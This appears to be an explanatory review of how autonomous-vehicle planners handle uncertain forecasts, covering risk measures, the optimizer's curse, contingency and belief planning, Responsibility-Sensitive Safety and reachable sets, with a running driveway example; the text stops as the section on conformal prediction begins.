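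Planners can also give more of the permitted risk to the dangerous instants. This wastes less of it, but *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that the method still neglects correlations. Hunter's inequality tightens the usual sum by subtracting, for each pair of neighbouring instants, the probability of colliding at both. In the driveway example it gives 6 × 0.5% − 5 × 0.5% = 0.5%, which is exactly right. *Upper Bounds for Continuous-Time End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2022) uses it to derive tighter bounds than the usual sum without underestimating the risk.

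The most direct remedy is to sample complete futures and calculate the share in which the car crashes at any point, so that each crash counts once. Plain sampling needs many more than 1/p samples to estimate a probability p well. Janson and colleagues reduced the number of samples by drawing dangerous futures more often and correcting for the oversampling, but their planner still took roughly 5 to 10 seconds on a 2015-era computer, which is much too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

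It is sometimes right to treat risks as independent. In *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi, 2023), a robot under falling rocks faces a new risk at every moment, whereas a robot near a pillar whose position is uncertain faces a single unknown that stays the same. Driving involves both kinds of risk, since six checks on one driver share a single unknown but different drivers make separate decisions. A car that passes 100 driveways at a risk of 0.5% each has a 39% chance of at least one crash, even though every pass satisfies the 1% limit. Zheng and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the car's entire future in their general formulation, and concede that nobody can solve that problem exactly.

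### Axioms for measuring risk

Majumdar and Pavone tried to settle which rule a robot should use by asking what any sensible measure of risk must satisfy. They imagine a regulator that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. The size of the deposit is the measured risk. Assuming that all costs are in money, they propose six axioms:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its deposit must be at least as large.
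- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost c adds exactly c to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by the same factor multiplies the deposit by that factor.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
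- Law invariance: the deposit depends only on how likely each cost is, and not on which event causes it.

Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six. The mean plus the variance, a popular alternative, satisfies only law invariance. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so a robot minimizing this measure would choose the second. The first scores higher because its one unusually low cost increases the variance.

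Value at risk is not subadditive, meaning that the value at risk of two combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate values. This matters for chance constraints, because limiting the probability of a positive cost to α is the same as requiring VaR_α to be zero or less. Suppose a car passes two driveways at full speed, each with a 0.8% chance that someone pulls out and causes a crash with a cost of 1000. At the 1% level, the value at risk is 0 for each driveway but 1000 for the two together, because the combined chance of a crash is about 1.6%. A planner that applied the 1% limit to each road user separately would approve both passes, even though together they exceed it.

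The axioms rule out some bad measures but don't identify a best one. Every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and expected cost and CVaR still give opposite answers at p = 0.1%. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the same task, but a measure learned this way would also reproduce people's misjudgements.

They also doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. The axioms make sense for two robots that an owner could run separately, but less sense for a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it can't do those two tasks independently. Positive homogeneity is also open to question. Majumdar and Pavone defend it as a change of units, but a loss ten times as large is a bigger loss, whatever the units. An owner who could survive one claim but not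 a claim ten times as large might reasonably want more than ten times the deposit for the larger one.

Making several decisions in sequence creates a harder problem. Suppose a planner accepts a plan only if the mean cost of the worst two-thirds of cases is at most 3. A second from now, the robot will be in one of two equally likely situations. In one, the plan certainly costs 3. In the other, it costs 4 or 0 with equal probability, and the mean of the worst two-thirds is again 3. The planner would therefore accept the plan in either situation. But it rejects the plan now, because the worst two-thirds of all cases consists of all the 4s and most of the 3s, with a mean of 3.375.

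Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the risk measure one step at a time, working back from the end of the plan. This removes the inconsistency, but they admit that the resulting number is hard to interpret. It is no longer the mean cost over any particular share of cases.

### When the forecast is wrong

All these rules depend on the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives the car in the driveway a 0.1% chance of pulling out when the true chance is 5%. A planner that minimises expected cost compares 1 for keeping speed with 2.01 for easing off, and keeps its speed. The true expected costs are 50 for keeping speed and 2.4 for easing off. A 1% chance constraint also permits keeping speed. The reverse mistake does far less harm. If the forecast is 5% and the true chance is 0.1%, the planner eases off at an expected cost of 2.01 instead of 1. Understating low probabilities is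 therefore the more serious calibration error, and the crash and recall record is the best place to look for it.

CVaR offers some protection against forecasting errors. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every measure satisfying the first four axioms, including CVaR, equals the highest expected cost over some set of alternative probability distributions. When CVaR is calculated over the worst 1% of cases, that set includes distributions in which an outcome is up to 100 times as likely as forecast. The forecaster in this example was wrong by a factor of 50, so CVaR still favours easing off, at 2.8 compared with 100 for not easing off. It would not favour easing off if the forecast probability were below one in 50,000, or if the forecaster had left out the possibility of the car pulling out.

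A forecast made of a few samples can easily leave out an unlikely event. Meng and colleagues' planner draws ten futures for the surrounding traffic and penalises the worst 10% at each instant, which is one sample. If a car has a 5% chance of pulling out, there is a 60% chance that none of ten independent samples includes it.

In a closed-loop test on 100 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, the planner still completed 96% without colliding or leaving the route, compared with 67% for DIPP, a planner that uses a single forecast. In a second test, on the Argoverse 2 dataset, the planner completed 92% and DIPP 93%. The other cars only replayed their recorded movements in both tests.

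Most of the gain in the Waymo scenarios probably didn't come from weighing several futures. When Meng and colleagues replaced the learned forecasts with ones that assumed a constant speed and turn rate, success fell only to 91%. When they removed the learned first guess from which the planner starts its search, success fell to 66%, about the same as DIPP. Changing the number of samples from ten to five or twenty made a difference of one or two scenarios.

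### The optimizer's curse

Even a forecaster with no overall bias can mislead a planner that compares many plans. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the best estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. This happens because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too favorable.

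If ten plans are equally good and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution, the plan with the highest estimate looks 1.54 standard deviations better than it is, on average. The figure is 0.85 for three plans and would be about 1.74 for the 15 that PDM-Closed generates.

The proof compares the chosen plan, which has the highest estimate, with the best plan, which has the highest true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. So its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best plan's error. The best plan's error averages zero, because its estimate is unbiased and nobody selected it for that estimate. The chosen plan's error must therefore average zero or more.

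The effect shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others, though less quickly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation after a reader found an error. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 in the original paper. Errors that all the options share also weaken the effect. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) illustrates this using Smith and Winkler's paper. Candidate trajectories in one scene usually share a forecast. If the forecast omits a pedestrian, all the plans that pass through the pedestrian's position look equally good even though they are all wrong.

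When plans are equally good, picking one whose cost was underestimated by chance only makes the planner overconfident. It can also make the planner choose a worse plan when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose easing off has a known cost of 2.4, and nine untested manoeuvres each have a true cost of 4, estimated with an error of standard deviation 2. There is an 88% chance that at least one of the nine will seem to have a lower cost than easing off, and the planner will then choose it. A limit on estimated risk has a similar weakness, since a wide enough search will find plans that pass only because the planner has underestimated their risk.

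When *DriveTTO* (2026) gave six driving planners a larger pool of candidate trajectories, the best plan in the pool improved, but a single learned scorer picked worse plans. In one stopping scene, moving the requested endpoint just 5 centimetres sideways changed the driving score from 100 to zero.

By contrast, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, searched for trajectories that a learned scorer rated highly, and improved the benchmark results of seven planners. A bigger search raises both the quality of the best plan found and the chance of finding one that the scorer overrates, so it can lead to a better or worse choice. Xu and colleagues started their search from the planner's own proposals, which may have kept it among trajectories that the scorer rates accurately. *DriveTTO* also reports gains from a search that narrows in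 on promising endpoints, so its criticism applies to broad sampling with an imperfect scorer rather than to search in general.

### Shrinkage, ensembles and penalties for doubt

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism and move it towards what experience suggests. In the simplest case,

adjusted estimate = m + k · (estimate − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here m is the average true cost of such plans, τ is the spread of their true costs, and σ is the typical error of the estimate. If m = 4, τ = 1 and σ = 2 for the nine untested manoeuvres, then k is 0.2. An estimate of 1 becomes 3.4, and the planner again chooses to ease off. If every plan had the same m and k, shrinkage would make the planner less optimistic but would not change its choice.

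Shrinkage removes the average disappointment if m, τ and σ are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those numbers come from. A driving company can answer this better than most decision-makers because it can compare thousands of past plans with what happened next.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, did something similar for clearance, the smallest gap between the car and any other road user. They used 300 nuPlan drives, each with 15 candidate trajectories. On half the drives, they measured how far the selected plan's predicted clearance exceeded the recorded clearance. They ranked the 150 errors, took the 136th smallest as a correction, and subtracted it from the predictions on the other drives. Because they measured the errors after selection, the correction covers both the optimizer's curse and ordinary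 forecasting mistakes, although it can't separate the two.

Predictions from a single forecast needed a correction of 1.43 metres, while those from the CVaR of many sampled futures needed only 0.03 metres. CVaR's more pessimistic starting figure explains only part of the difference, since 87% of the test plans still had a clearance of zero or more after the correction, compared with 69% for the single forecast. The correction depended heavily on location. For the single forecast, it was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore, so a correction from one city could be badly wrong in another.

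Better estimates of clearance did not clearly make the car safer. In 50 closed-loop scenarios, Chang and Ahmed let an uncorrected version of their check override PDM-Closed's choice. The smallest gap, averaged across the scenarios, rose from 1.22 to 1.24 metres, a difference well within the noise.

Another reply is to average several models, so that a plan isn't chosen because of a mistake in one of them. If five models had independent errors of equal size, their average would typically be off by less than half as much as a single model. The expected overestimate for the plan that looks best among ten equally good ones would fall from 1.54 to 0.69 standard deviations of a single model's error. Models trained on the same data share many mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. In simulated robot control, *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) found that averaging over several learned models made the planner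 less able to exploit any one model's errors.

A planner can also penalise disagreement between the models directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, which scores a plan by adding up, over its steps,

γᵗ · (reward − 5 · cost − 1 · variance)

where γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later steps, and the variance measures how much the models disagree about the next state. The weights 5 and 1 are default settings that an engineer would tune.

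Suppose four models give no chance of a car pulling out of the driveway and a fifth gives 0.5%. The average is 0.1%, so keeping speed has an expected cost of 1, compared with about 2 for easing off. But the models' individual estimates of the cost of keeping speed are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Adding one standard deviation raises the cost of keeping speed to 3, while easing off stays at about 2, so the planner eases off.

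Such penalties can fail in the same way as scoring plans by the mean plus the variance. If four models estimate one plan's cost at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another's at 2, 2, 3 and 4, a penalty on the variance of those estimates can favour the second plan, although none of the models gives it a lower cost. Penalising uncertainty more does not always help either. The system in *EfficientTDMPC* already penalised uncertainty when it recomputed plans for training, and also applying the penalty when it acted did not improve its performance on four simulated humanoid tasks.

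## The view that a plan should be ready for each future

The car gives up little by slowing down at the driveway, because it can choose its next move a second later, when the other driver has either stopped or pulled out. Contingency planning builds that later choice into the plan, which has one shared first part and a separate continuation for each forecast future.

### How a contingency plan works

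In a typical design, the planner repeats these steps at every cycle:

1. It takes K futures from the forecast, each with a probability. At the driveway, K is 2: "stops" and "pulls out".
2. It proposes a first segment, perhaps one second long, and checks that the segment is safe in all K futures.
3. From the point where the segment ends, it finds the best continuation for each future separately.
4. It adds the cost of the segment to the probability-weighted costs of the continuations, and picks the segment with the lowest total.
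5. The car drives the start of that segment, and then the planner replans.

Written as an optimisation, the planner chooses a shared segment s and continuations b₁ to b_K to minimise

C(s) + Σ pᵢ · Cᵢ(s, bᵢ)

The segment s must be safe in every future, but continuation bᵢ needs to be safe only in future i. Each continuation must begin at the position and speed where s ends, and the car must be physically able to follow s and each continuation.

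Zheng and colleagues, who reviewed the field in 2026, formulate the same idea differently. They give each future its own full trajectory and require any two trajectories to use identical controls until the car's observations could distinguish the two futures. Control engineers call this non-anticipativity. Without it, the optimiser would plan to brake from the first instant in one future and keep speed in the other, as though the driver's choice were already known.

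In their version, the safety constraints apply in full to every listed future, and the probabilities affect only the costs. If the list includes "pulls out" with a probability of one in 100,000, the car must still keep a safe way out, although minimising expected cost would let it keep its speed. So whoever chooses which futures to list also decides how much risk the car takes.

### The value of waiting

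Suppose the other car has a 5% chance of pulling out, and the planner must choose the whole manoeuvre now. Keeping speed has an expected loss of 50 and braking hard has a loss of 20, so it brakes hard. A planner that can decide a second later can ease off the accelerator instead, with an expected loss of 2.4, so the value of waiting is 17.6.

| Chance that the car pulls out | Best cost if the planner must decide now | Best cost if it may decide later | Value of waiting |
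|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| 2% | 20 | 2.16 | 17.84 |
| 5% | 20 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Waiting is worth most at 2%, where a planner that had to decide immediately would be indifferent between keeping its speed and braking hard. It is worth nothing at 0.1%, because even a planner that could wait would keep its speed.

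Part of the 17.6 comes from slowing in two stages, which has a lower penalty in this example than braking hard at once. That is why the last row still shows a value of 10, although nothing remains to learn.

### From two paths to trees

Hardy and Campbell (2013), in *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, optimised several paths together, using bounds on the probability of collision that are quick to compute. In simulation, their planner drove more aggressively than one with a single path, without being less safe overall. A car with a safe path for each future can keep its speed for longer than one whose single path has to allow for all of them.

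Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, combined this approach with a learned forecaster that predicts whole scenes. LookOut charges the shared segment for its worst future and averages only the continuations:

max over i of C(s, i) + Σ pᵢ · Cᵢ(s, bᵢ)

The car will drive the same first second whichever future occurs, so a good average across the futures does not make up for hitting someone in one of them during that second. LookOut considers about 240 one-second segments, each with about 260 four-second continuations.

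In model predictive control (MPC), an agent plans over a limited horizon, executes the first action and replans. Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) let such a plan split repeatedly in *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*. In their model, the other driver follows one of a few policies, such as keeping speed or changing lanes, and may switch at each branching point. They include other drivers' reactions in a simple way, by making the probability of each policy depend on where the plan has taken the self-driving car. Their planner can also minimise CVaR instead of expected cost, to guard against wrong probabilities. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024) connects branch MPC to learned predictors and keeps the tree small by splitting only once.

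Some recent systems do not weight the branches by probability. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds up the branches' objective functions, so an unlikely future affects the shared segment as much as a likely one. It does use probabilities for its initial guess, which is a weighted average of the car's own predicted trajectories. That average may run through an obstacle, in which case the later optimisation has to correct it.

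### Closed-loop tests

Cui and colleagues tested LookOut in 18-second simulations based on difficult recorded scenes. Other road users followed their recordings until the self-driving car diverged from the recording, then reacted to it. In the most useful comparison, an ordinary planner received the same 15 forecast futures and chose the one trajectory with the lowest expected cost. It collided in 12.8% of simulations and advanced 55.9 metres on average, while LookOut collided in 7.9% and advanced 62.7 metres.

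This is direct but limited evidence for separate continuations. The published percentages fit a set of 164 simulations, in which case the ordinary planner would have collided in 21 of them and LookOut in 13. Chance could plausibly produce a difference of eight. An ordinary planner with a simpler forecaster collided in 8.5% of simulations, which would be only one more than LookOut, though it covered less distance. LookOut's advantage in distance is clearer than its advantage in safety. It also moved sideways more sharply than the ordinary planners.

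The 2025 test by Bouzidi and colleagues points the same way, although their contingency planner kept its lead even with perfect forecasts.

Zhong and colleagues tested CoPlanner on the 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. With a rule-based refinement step, CoPlanner scored 94.5 in replayed traffic and 93.1 in reacting traffic, while PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. The best rival, Diffusion Planner with refinement, was about 0.2 points behind CoPlanner, at 94.3 and 92.9. On 272 harder scenarios, CoPlanner scored lower than that rival, with 78.6 against 82.0 in reacting traffic.

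Scoring plans against several futures added little to CoPlanner's total score. In the test with reacting traffic, the full system scored 93.13, while a version that used standard scoring over a four-second window scored 92.95. Extending the standard scoring to eight seconds lowered the total to 91.97 but gave the best collision score of the three. Using several futures mainly improved comfort and time to collision.

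CoPlanner also tests the idea less directly than its name suggests. It generates three versions of the next four seconds, each with its own movements for the surrounding traffic. It checks the first segment of its plan in each version only against that version's traffic, then picks the version with the best overall score. If the car in the driveway stays put in one version and pulls out in another, CoPlanner can pick the version where the car stays put and keep its speed. A contingency planner would need one segment that is safe in both. For the period after those four seconds, CoPlanner chooses a single trajectory by its average score over three sampled futures, whereas LookOut would plan a separate response to each.

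There is less published evidence for CogDrive's planner. Huang and colleagues report good forecasting accuracy on two datasets, but illustrate the planning with only one intersection. The car slows slightly while it is unclear whether an oncoming vehicle will yield, then accelerates once that looks likely. The oncoming vehicle replays its recorded movements, so it would have yielded whatever the car did.

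Researchers have also tested contingency planning on real vehicles. The Stanford thesis *Contingency model predictive control for automated vehicles* describes experiments in which a car had to avoid an obstacle or cope with a sudden loss of tyre grip. It compares contingency planning with a naive planner that ignores the emergency and with one that always plans for the worst case, and it describes the contingency planner's approach to potential emergencies as safe and intuitive. Such experiments show that a car can execute these plans, but there are too few of them to estimate how often the car would crash.

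### Planning over beliefs

A contingency plan usually assumes that at the branching time the car will simply know which future it is in. In practice, evidence about a driver's intentions arrives gradually. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, can represent this. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state of the world, and updates it after every observation. It chooses actions according to

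V(b) = min over a of [ c(b, a) + Σₒ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here b is the current belief, a is an action, c is its immediate expected cost, o is a possible observation, and b′ is the belief after that action and observation. V is the lowest expected total cost from then on. The agent therefore plans for changes in its own belief. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* treats this as a basic requirement for an agent that can't see everything.

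Suppose the other car creeps further forward 90% of the time when its driver is about to pull out, and 20% of the time when the driver is about to stop. Seeing it creep would raise the estimated probability that it will pull out from 5% to 19%, and seeing it stay still would lower that probability to 0.65%. Both are above 0.2%, the point at which easing off becomes the better choice. The autonomous car should therefore ease off either way, and making the observation first would not improve that choice.

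Other observations require an extra action, which can be worth its cost. If the car knew at once what the other driver would do, it could keep its speed when the other car was going to stop and ease off when it wasn't. Its expected cost would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 2.4 without that knowledge, so it should accept a cost of up to 1.9 to find out. If moving to the other side of its lane cost 1 and revealed the answer, the total would be 1.5. Drivers similarly edge forward at a blind junction mainly to get a better view.

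A contingency planner with a fixed branching time would not move the car sideways to gain information. In its model, the car learns which future it is in at the same moment whatever it does, so moving sideways only adds a cost of 1. Zheng and colleagues describe more active planners, in which the car's actions can change what other drivers do and how soon the car can tell the futures apart.

POMDPs are hard to solve. The dissertation *Safety and Efficiency in Autonomous Vehicles Through Planning with Uncertainty* calls them a systematic framework for a vehicle's sequence of decisions, but notes that optimal policies are hard to find in continuous physical settings. Chen and colleagues add that POMDPs with a finite set of states and actions are often too coarse for driving, while the usual simplifications of continuous POMDPs tend to lose the separate modes.

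*RACP* (2024) takes an intermediate approach. It maintains a Bayesian belief about which policy each nearby driver is following, and weights the futures by that belief when it optimises the shared segment. As evidence for one future grows, the shared segment shifts towards the best response to that future.

### When to branch

The branching time is the moment when the shared segment ends and the continuations begin. Suppose the driveway is 30 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. An emergency stop takes 12 metres, so the car can keep its speed for 1.3 seconds and still stop. A comfortable stop takes 24 metres, so the car would have to start braking within 0.4 seconds. If it first brakes comfortably to 40 km/h, it has about 1.9 seconds before it must begin an emergency stop, which gives it roughly 0.6 seconds more to watch the other driver.

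A planner with a branching time of 0.4 seconds would calculate that the car can keep its speed and still stop comfortably. But the other driver may still be hesitating after 0.4 seconds. Each new plan then assumes that the driver's intention will be clear in another 0.4 seconds, and the car uses up the road it needed for a gentle stop. If its safety constraints are strict, it will still stop, but only by braking hard.

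A late branching time has the opposite fault. CoPlanner branches after four seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h would travel 56 metres, well past the driveway. The whole shared segment must be safe in both futures, so the car would have to slow a good deal for a driver who will probably stay put. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the split comes after the planning horizon, a single plan has to satisfy every future.

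Planners can instead set the branching time according to the scene. One approach in the review splits the plan where the car's best trajectories for the different futures begin to diverge. Another waits until the predicted futures are far enough apart to distinguish statistically. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) describes a planner that adapts how long it postpones the decision. Zheng and colleagues explain that the underlying reachability calculation finds the last moment at which the shared plan still leaves a safe continuation in every future. If the other driver's intentions are still unclear by then, the car has to take the cautious branch.

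### Missing futures and too many branches

A plan can be ready only for the futures on its list. At the driveway, the continuations for "stops" and "pulls out" may both be useless if a child runs out from behind the car. The list, like any forecast made of a few samples, can also omit a driver's less likely choices.

LookOut tries to avoid this by training a sampler to produce futures that call for different responses from the car. The training alone did not reduce collisions. When the planner gave all futures equal weight, it collided in 9.15% of simulations, whether the futures came from the trained sampler or from ordinary random sampling. The rate fell to 7.93% only when the trained sampler's futures also had estimated probabilities. That difference is about two simulations, which is weak evidence of how much the probabilities helped.

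Hidden road users need different treatment, because the forecaster can't predict the movements of someone the car hasn't detected. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) includes them in a tree of plans. Its planner calculates everywhere a hidden road user could reach and keeps available a branch in which the car brakes, but it does not drive as though someone were certainly there.

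Planning for more futures quickly takes much more computation. If five nearby vehicles each have three options, the scene has 3⁵ = 243 combinations. If each vehicle can choose again later, it has 59,049. *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2011) grouped similar predictions so that each group needed only one path. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) describes a solver that saves time by working on the branches in parallel, and Zheng and colleagues cite other parallel methods that plan around hidden road users in tens of milliseconds. But these methods still depend on a limited tree of futures, and pruning the tree can remove a future that the plan needed to cover.

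Predictions should be grouped by what the car would have to do. Two predictions in which the other car pulls out at slightly different angles may need the same response, and can share a branch. A prediction that looks almost identical on the map, but leaves the other car's nose half a metre further into the lane, may need a different response and therefore its own branch.

### Segments with no good continuation

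A shared segment can be safe in every future and still leave the car unable to avoid a later crash. Suppose one continuation of a five-second plan ends with the car travelling at 50 km/h, 5 metres behind a stationary lorry. The plan satisfies its constraints because the car hits nothing within the five seconds, but a crash is now unavoidable. Zheng and colleagues therefore require each continuation to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, under the assumed model of the road and other traffic. A car stopped in a protected place would usually meet this requirement.

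Sometimes no segment meets the constraints, for instance when the other car comes into view too late for the self-driving car to stop or steer around it. An optimiser with strict constraints then returns no plan. Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing each safety constraint with a large penalty for breaking it, so the planner can still choose the least bad option. CoPlanner makes an emergency stop if none of its first segments passes the safety check, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it may still fail when all its sampled futures are infeasible. In the example of the two cars, the self-driving car could only have prepared before the other car came into view, by approaching the driveway more slowly.

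## The view that plans should hold against a bounded set of futures

A contingency plan protects the car only against the futures on its list. Some engineers instead define a prediction set, a range of possible actions by other road users that is meant to contain what they will actually do, and accept only plans that stay safe across the whole range. A future in the set with a probability of one in ten thousand counts as much as a likely one, while futures outside the set have no effect on the plan.

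The choice of boundary therefore matters a great deal. Engineers base it either on assumptions about how people drive or on a record of past forecasting errors.

### A safe distance from assumed limits

The best-known assumptions come from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) named its model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They accept that no car can rule out every accident. A car with traffic on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it, and the only way never to be in that position is not to drive. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause an accident and that it make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

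The model turns five rules into formulas. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see well. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

For the first rule, the worst case is that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate B. The car behind needs a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car starts at speed v_r and the front car at v_f, the rear car covers

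v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b

before it stops, and the front car covers v_f² / 2B. The safe distance is the difference between the two, or zero if the difference is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it reacts and reaches 21.5 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² takes it another 57.8 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be about 43 metres. If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 28.9 metres and the required gap to about 14 metres.

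| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Gap if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 m/s² | 43 m | 14 m |
| 10 m/s² | 48 m | 19 m |
| Stops instantly | 68 m | 39 m |

A car that keeps this distance never has to look far into the future. If the gap is safe at the start and the rear car responds as the model requires each time the gap shrinks to the limit, it will always either restore a safe gap or stop without a collision, because the formula defines the distance that way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proved it safe and optimal for movement along the lane.

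RSS also needs little computation. The car works out its proper response to every other vehicle separately, then obeys the strictest limit. With five other vehicles, it makes five calculations, whereas a contingency planner might have to consider 243 combinations of what those vehicles could do.

The guarantee depends on the constants, though. If the rear car follows at 14 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car may hit it without having broken any rule. Larger margins reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 72 km/h could carry about 3,700 cars an hour at the 14-metre gap and 1,500 at the 43-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and point out that assuming unlimited braking means treating every car in front as if it were standing still.

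### The driveway under RSS

The RSS safety model often doesn't make the car slow down at the driveway, because a car on the road has priority over one leaving the driveway. RSS treats the distance as safe if the car leaving the driveway could speed up for its response time, then brake, and still stop short of the lane. As long as this holds, the car on the road may drive normally.

If a car creeping forward at 0.5 m/s accelerated at 3 m/s² for a response time of 0.5 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s², it would stop in about 1.1 metres. When its nose is 1.5 metres from the lane, RSS therefore permits the self-driving car to keep its speed. The rule does not depend on the probability p, so it permits this even at p = 5%, where easing off has by far the lower expected loss.

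The result again depends on the assumed response time. A human driver might need a full second to respond, and the creeping car could then travel 3.5 metres before stopping. It would no longer count as safely outside the lane, and the self-driving car would need enough room to stop behind it.

A car with priority must still respond to someone who has already entered the road. If another car pulls out while there is room to brake, the self-driving car must brake. If the other car pulls out too late for that, its driver is responsible for the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a pedestrian waiting at a red light, whom the car may pass at normal speed.

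So RSS limits blame directly and limits harm only indirectly. A defender could rightly reply that drivers already rely on priority in this way, and that traffic would stop moving if they didn't. But human drivers also slow down when someone who should wait looks as if they won't.

### Reachable sets

A stricter planner could ignore priority and consider everything the other car could physically do. A road user's reachable set contains every position it could occupy at a given time, within limits on speed, acceleration and turning. A stationary car that can accelerate at 3 m/s² could move up to 1.5 metres in one second, 6 metres in two and 24 metres in four. The planner accepts only trajectories that stay clear of the set at each instant.

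RSS uses sets of this kind where there are no lanes to follow, as in a car park. It takes all the trajectories each vehicle could follow while braking or driving on, and checks whether any collide. For a pedestrian standing on a residential road, the set reaches 50 centimetres in every direction, assuming a half-second delay and a limit of 2 m/s² on both acceleration and braking.

Engineers can also work out which situations the car itself must avoid. Zheng and colleagues describe safety filters that keep the car inside a control-invariant set, meaning a set of states where at least one available action always keeps the car in the set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is one way to calculate such a set. The filter changes the planner's command only when it would take the car outside the set.

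A planner that must avoid the whole reachable set would stop at some driveways and wait, an instance of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Suppose a stationary car in a driveway has its nose 2 metres from the self-driving car's path. Accelerating at 3 m/s², it could be in the way within 1.2 seconds. The self-driving car is approaching at 50 km/h and needs 12 metres to make an emergency stop. Once it is closer than that, it has to get past, which takes about 1.4 seconds if it is 5 metres long and the other car is 2 metres wide. Driving at a different steady speed doesn't help, because getting past from the last point where it could stop always takes at least 1.3 seconds.

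Hidden road users make the set of futures harder to choose. The most cautious assumption is that every spot the car can't see contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption as far too defensive. A usable set has to leave out some physically possible futures, and someone has to decide which ones.

### Agreeing on what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the constants, because these determine what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission. It similarly describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

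The engineering association IEEE addressed part of this task in its standard 2846-2022. According to its working group, the standard defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour in a set of scenarios. Developers have to consider these assumptions when they build a safety model. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025.

Identifying an assumption is easier than choosing its value. A developer may agree that the car ahead could brake suddenly but still have to decide whether to assume it slows at 8 or 10 m/s². IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers ways to choose such values for a given situation, update them as the situation changes, and validate them by analysing how the safety model behaves when it uses them. The working group states that following this practice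 does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

Explicit limits also help crash investigators, who can check whether the front car braked harder than the model allows or the car behind was too close. IEEE argues for formal safety models more generally because engineers can verify them and see how they produce decisions.

### A set drawn from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about braking or priority by measuring how wrong the forecaster has been. Suppose engineers have 99 forecasts of where a pedestrian would be in two seconds, and a record of where each pedestrian actually was. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres. They then draw a circle with that radius around the next forecast. The pedestrian will be inside it with a probability of at least 95%.

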